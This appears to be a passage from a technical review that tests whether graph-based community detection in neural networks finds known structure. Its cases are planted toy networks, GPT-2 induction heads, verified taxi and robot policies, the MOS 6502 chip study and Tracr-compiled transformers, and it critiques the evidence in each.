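|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | Yes | No | No |
| Ribbon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two lines | No | Yes | No |
| Rectangle | No | Yes | Yes |

The left and right sides distinguish a ribbon from a cross and a rectangle from two lines. One community in the first hidden layer relies mainly on two small areas near the edges, halfway up the picture, where those sides would be. The network uses this community mainly for these four diagrams. This is fairly good evidence that the community detects the sides, although nobody predicted the match in advance. Many of the other communities are harder to explain, partly because several in the same layer have similar inputs and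 effects.

### Two digits side by side

The networks that Hod and colleagues trained to give the last digit of a sum are another planted case. The two digits in each picture are independent, but a network need not process them separately.

To see what a first-layer cluster responds to, the researchers correlated each unit's activation with every pixel, which gives one picture per unit. Some units in a cluster may respond in opposite ways, so they reversed the sign of any picture that disagreed with the others before averaging them. These averages indicate that almost every cluster follows one half of the image. The averages for random groups of the same size were less one-sided. This was true for both weight graphs and co-activation graphs.

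An untrained network would probably not show this, since random weights connect each first-layer unit to both halves, so the clusters seem to follow a division the network learned. However, Hod and colleagues made the comparison by eye and present it as an illustration. A simple score would be the share of each cluster's total correlation that falls on one half.

The planted division also applies only to early layers, because the network must eventually combine the digits. Hod and colleagues describe one way to do it, with a hidden unit for each of the 100 possible pairs:

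hᵢⱼ = max(0, xᵢ + yⱼ − 1)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the left digit is i, and yⱼ is 1 if the right digit is j. The unit is active only if both are 1. Grouping such units into a community that matches one half of the picture would be a mistake, so a full test would need a different correct answer for each layer.

### Known copying heads in GPT-2

Large language models have no planted structure, but researchers have worked out what some of their parts do. Induction heads are attention heads that help a model copy: they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. (Arithmetic is another well-studied skill, and Shilov and colleagues report communities for it in Llama.)

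Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested whether a weight graph of GPT-2 small groups its five known induction heads together. The nodes are the model's 144 attention heads. Each head writes to a shared list of activations that later heads read, and an edge measures how well the directions that one head writes match those that another reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

W is the matrix the first head writes with, R is the matrix the second head reads with, and the bars denote a matrix's overall size. Wang kept the 1,051 of 28,512 possible edges that were unusually strong for their type and for the distance between the layers they connect. The Louvain algorithm then found five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads in each of ten runs. Five heads chosen at random would all fall into that community about once in 3,400 tries.

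Wang then fixed the outputs of some heads at their averages and measured how well the model could copy. Each prompt was 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. Only a model that can copy will predict the second half much better than the first.

| Heads fixed at their average | Copying lost |
|---|---|
| The community of 30 | 94.7% |
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| 30 random heads from the same layers | 1.9% (median of five sets) |

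GPT-2 is a much harder test than the three planted networks, since nobody designed it to have separate parts. The community clearly contains most of what the model needs for copying. Wang concludes that the other 25 heads include redundant machinery for copying. They may, but a comparison with the five induction heads plus 25 random ones would show whether these particular 25 matter. Wang ablated only this community, because its function was known beforehand, so the other four communities remain untested.

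*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) describes a similar procedure for communities based on co-activation. It switches off the heads in a community and compares the damage with that from switching off each of five random sets of the same size. Unlike Wang, it doesn't match the random sets by layer, so part of any difference could come from which layers the heads are in rather than how they are grouped.

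### Verified taxi and robot policies

*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* uses two networks whose behaviour is known exactly, although how they produce it is not. Each is a policy, which chooses an action in every state of a simulated environment. One drives a taxi that must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. The other controls a cleaning robot with a limited battery.

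A program called Storm verifies each policy. It starts from the first state and follows the actions the policy chooses until it has covered every state the policy can reach. It can then calculate the exact probability of an outcome. The taxi, for example, completes two jobs with a probability of 1. A verified policy can still be unsafe, as with the cleaning robot, which runs out of energy with a probability of 0.6.

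The researchers used the states from this process as inputs and built a separate co-activation graph for each set. In one comparison, they divided the taxi's states into critical and non-critical ones. A state is critical if the network's scores for the best and worst actions differ by at least 100. They applied the Louvain algorithm to each graph:

| States used to build the graph | Number of states | Modularity | Overlap of communities |
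|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, one job | 12 | 0.29 | 97% |
| Taxi, two jobs | 206 | 0.25 | |
| Taxi, critical | 22 | 0.25 | 93% |
| Taxi, non-critical | 184 | 0.23 | |
| Robot, running out of energy | Not stated | 0.37 | 95% |
| Robot, switching to the wrong room | Not stated | 0.35 | |

The paper concludes from the overlaps that the same regions of the network handle both situations. But it doesn't define the overlap or compare it with the overlap in an untrained network. If the communities mostly followed the layers, for instance, they would overlap no matter what the taxi was doing.

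Twelve states are also very few for calculating a correlation. Two unrelated units would have a correlation above 0.3 or below −0.3 about a third of the time. The twelve are all the states relevant to the first job, not a random sample, but many edges may still be coincidences. In both taxi comparisons, the smaller set of states has the higher modularity, which might be only because it has fewer states.

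The researchers also ranked the units by PageRank. The top unit was in the first hidden layer for one job and the third for two jobs. Among the inputs, the top features for two jobs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. When the researchers cut the connections from these features, the probability of finishing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25. They suggest that the taxi now picks one of four destinations at random, but it more likely drives to one fixed place that is right a quarter of the time, because the policy always chooses the same action in the same state.

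For one job, the top features were fuel, the horizontal position of the destination, and the number of jobs completed. Cutting their connections reduced the probability of success to zero. The high ranks of the last two are strange, because the destination is the same throughout the first job, the number of completed jobs stays at zero until the end, and a feature that never changes has no defined correlation with anything. Those ranks must come from states after the job is over, or from how the software handles constant values. Cutting a constant feature can still ruin the policy, for the same reason that zeroing a unit with an activation near 10 can.

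Verification selects and labels the states, and it measures the exact effect of cutting features. It can't confirm that a hidden unit is important or that a community has a function, and the researchers didn't remove any hidden units. They also didn't cut low-ranked or random features for comparison. The taxi's state has only ten different features, so they could have verified the policy after cutting each of the 120 possible sets of three.

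### A fully understood microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a system in which everything is known, the MOS 6502 chip. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used this chip, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical version. Engineers had photographed the chip, traced all connections between its 3,510 transistors, and built a simulation that could run the original games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the data as if it came from a brain.

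The researchers could judge an analysis by whether it led towards the known description of how the chip works. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

None of the standard methods did:

- *Clustering the wiring graph.* In the part of the chip with three registers, the algorithm found several "types" of transistor. One type held stored values and others mostly reversed signals. The groups reflected real patterns in the wiring, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups didn't explain how it computes.
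- *Removing transistors.* Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling 186 stopped just one. It would be easy to call one of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", but they perform simple operations that have nothing to do with any particular game.
- *Relating activity to the output.* Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.
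- *Estimating influence from activity.* Granger causality, which tests whether one signal helps predict another's future, found some real connections between parts of the chip. It also missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall.
- *Correlating pairs of transistors.* Most pairs had very weak correlations. But treating the transistors as independent gave badly wrong predictions of how many would switch together.

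The last result is the most relevant to co-activation graphs, and a one-bit adder shows how it can happen. The adder takes two random inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. The sum digit is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and the carry digit is 1 if both are.

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0 |
| Either input and the sum digit | 0 |
| Either input and the carry digit | 0.58 |
| Sum digit and carry digit | −0.58 |

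With Horta and colleagues' cut-off of 0.3, the sum digit has no edges, although A and B determine it completely. The same problem should arise in Hod and colleagues' networks. If all digits are equally common, the last digit of a sum is independent of either digit on its own. First-layer units that take input from only one digit should therefore have almost no correlation with the output units they help control.

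#### Lessons for neural networks

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains, and the same caution applies to artificial networks. The chip has on-off parts that people designed for separate purposes. A trained network has graded activations and often much more redundancy, and researchers can calculate gradients through it. The experiment also covered only the start of three games, so it may not have tested many of the chip's functions.

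As with parts of the chip, a community whose ablation harms one class or task more than others may still perform a general operation that this class or task happens to need. Jonas and Kording suggest isolating one operation at a time, for example by making the chip repeat the same calculation. Han and colleagues take a similar approach by using pairs of nearly identical problems.

Their standard of understanding is also higher than many graph studies need. A graph can show that a classifier treats shirts and coats alike without explaining how it recognises either. The chip example is a much more serious warning for claims about recurring computation, because finding a group of related parts is far from describing the step they perform.

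Jonas and Kording didn't apply Louvain or PageRank to the correlations between transistors. Doing so would be useful because engineers know which transistors belong to the registers, the decoder and the arithmetic unit. A researcher could compare the communities with these known groups using an adjusted Rand index instead of judging them by eye.

### Transformers compiled from programs

Tracr allows an even closer test. It compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows what every part does. Researchers have already used it to test several methods for finding circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a task.

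*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested its method on two compiled programs, one that reverses a list and one that calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are of a given kind. On the second program, the method's neuron-level circuit contained no unused parts. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) tested its pruning method on four programs that copy, repeat, reverse or swap parts of a sequence, and the method recovered every neuron in the compiled circuits.

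*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also reports perfect scores on four compiled programs. The test was rather easy. Any part of an attention head that wrote anything significant counted as belonging to the circuit, so the method only had to tell active parts from idle ones.

None of these studies tests communities, centrality or clustering coefficients, and there doesn't seem to be a published study that does so on a compiled transformer. A fairly simple test would be to compile a program with two separate subroutines, run random inputs through it, and check whether the communities match the subroutines. In a second program, both subroutines could depend on the same input, to check whether the shared signal merges their communities. Compiled weights are tidier than trained ones, so success wouldn't guarantee that the method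 works on a real language model, but failure would be stronger evidence that it doesn't.
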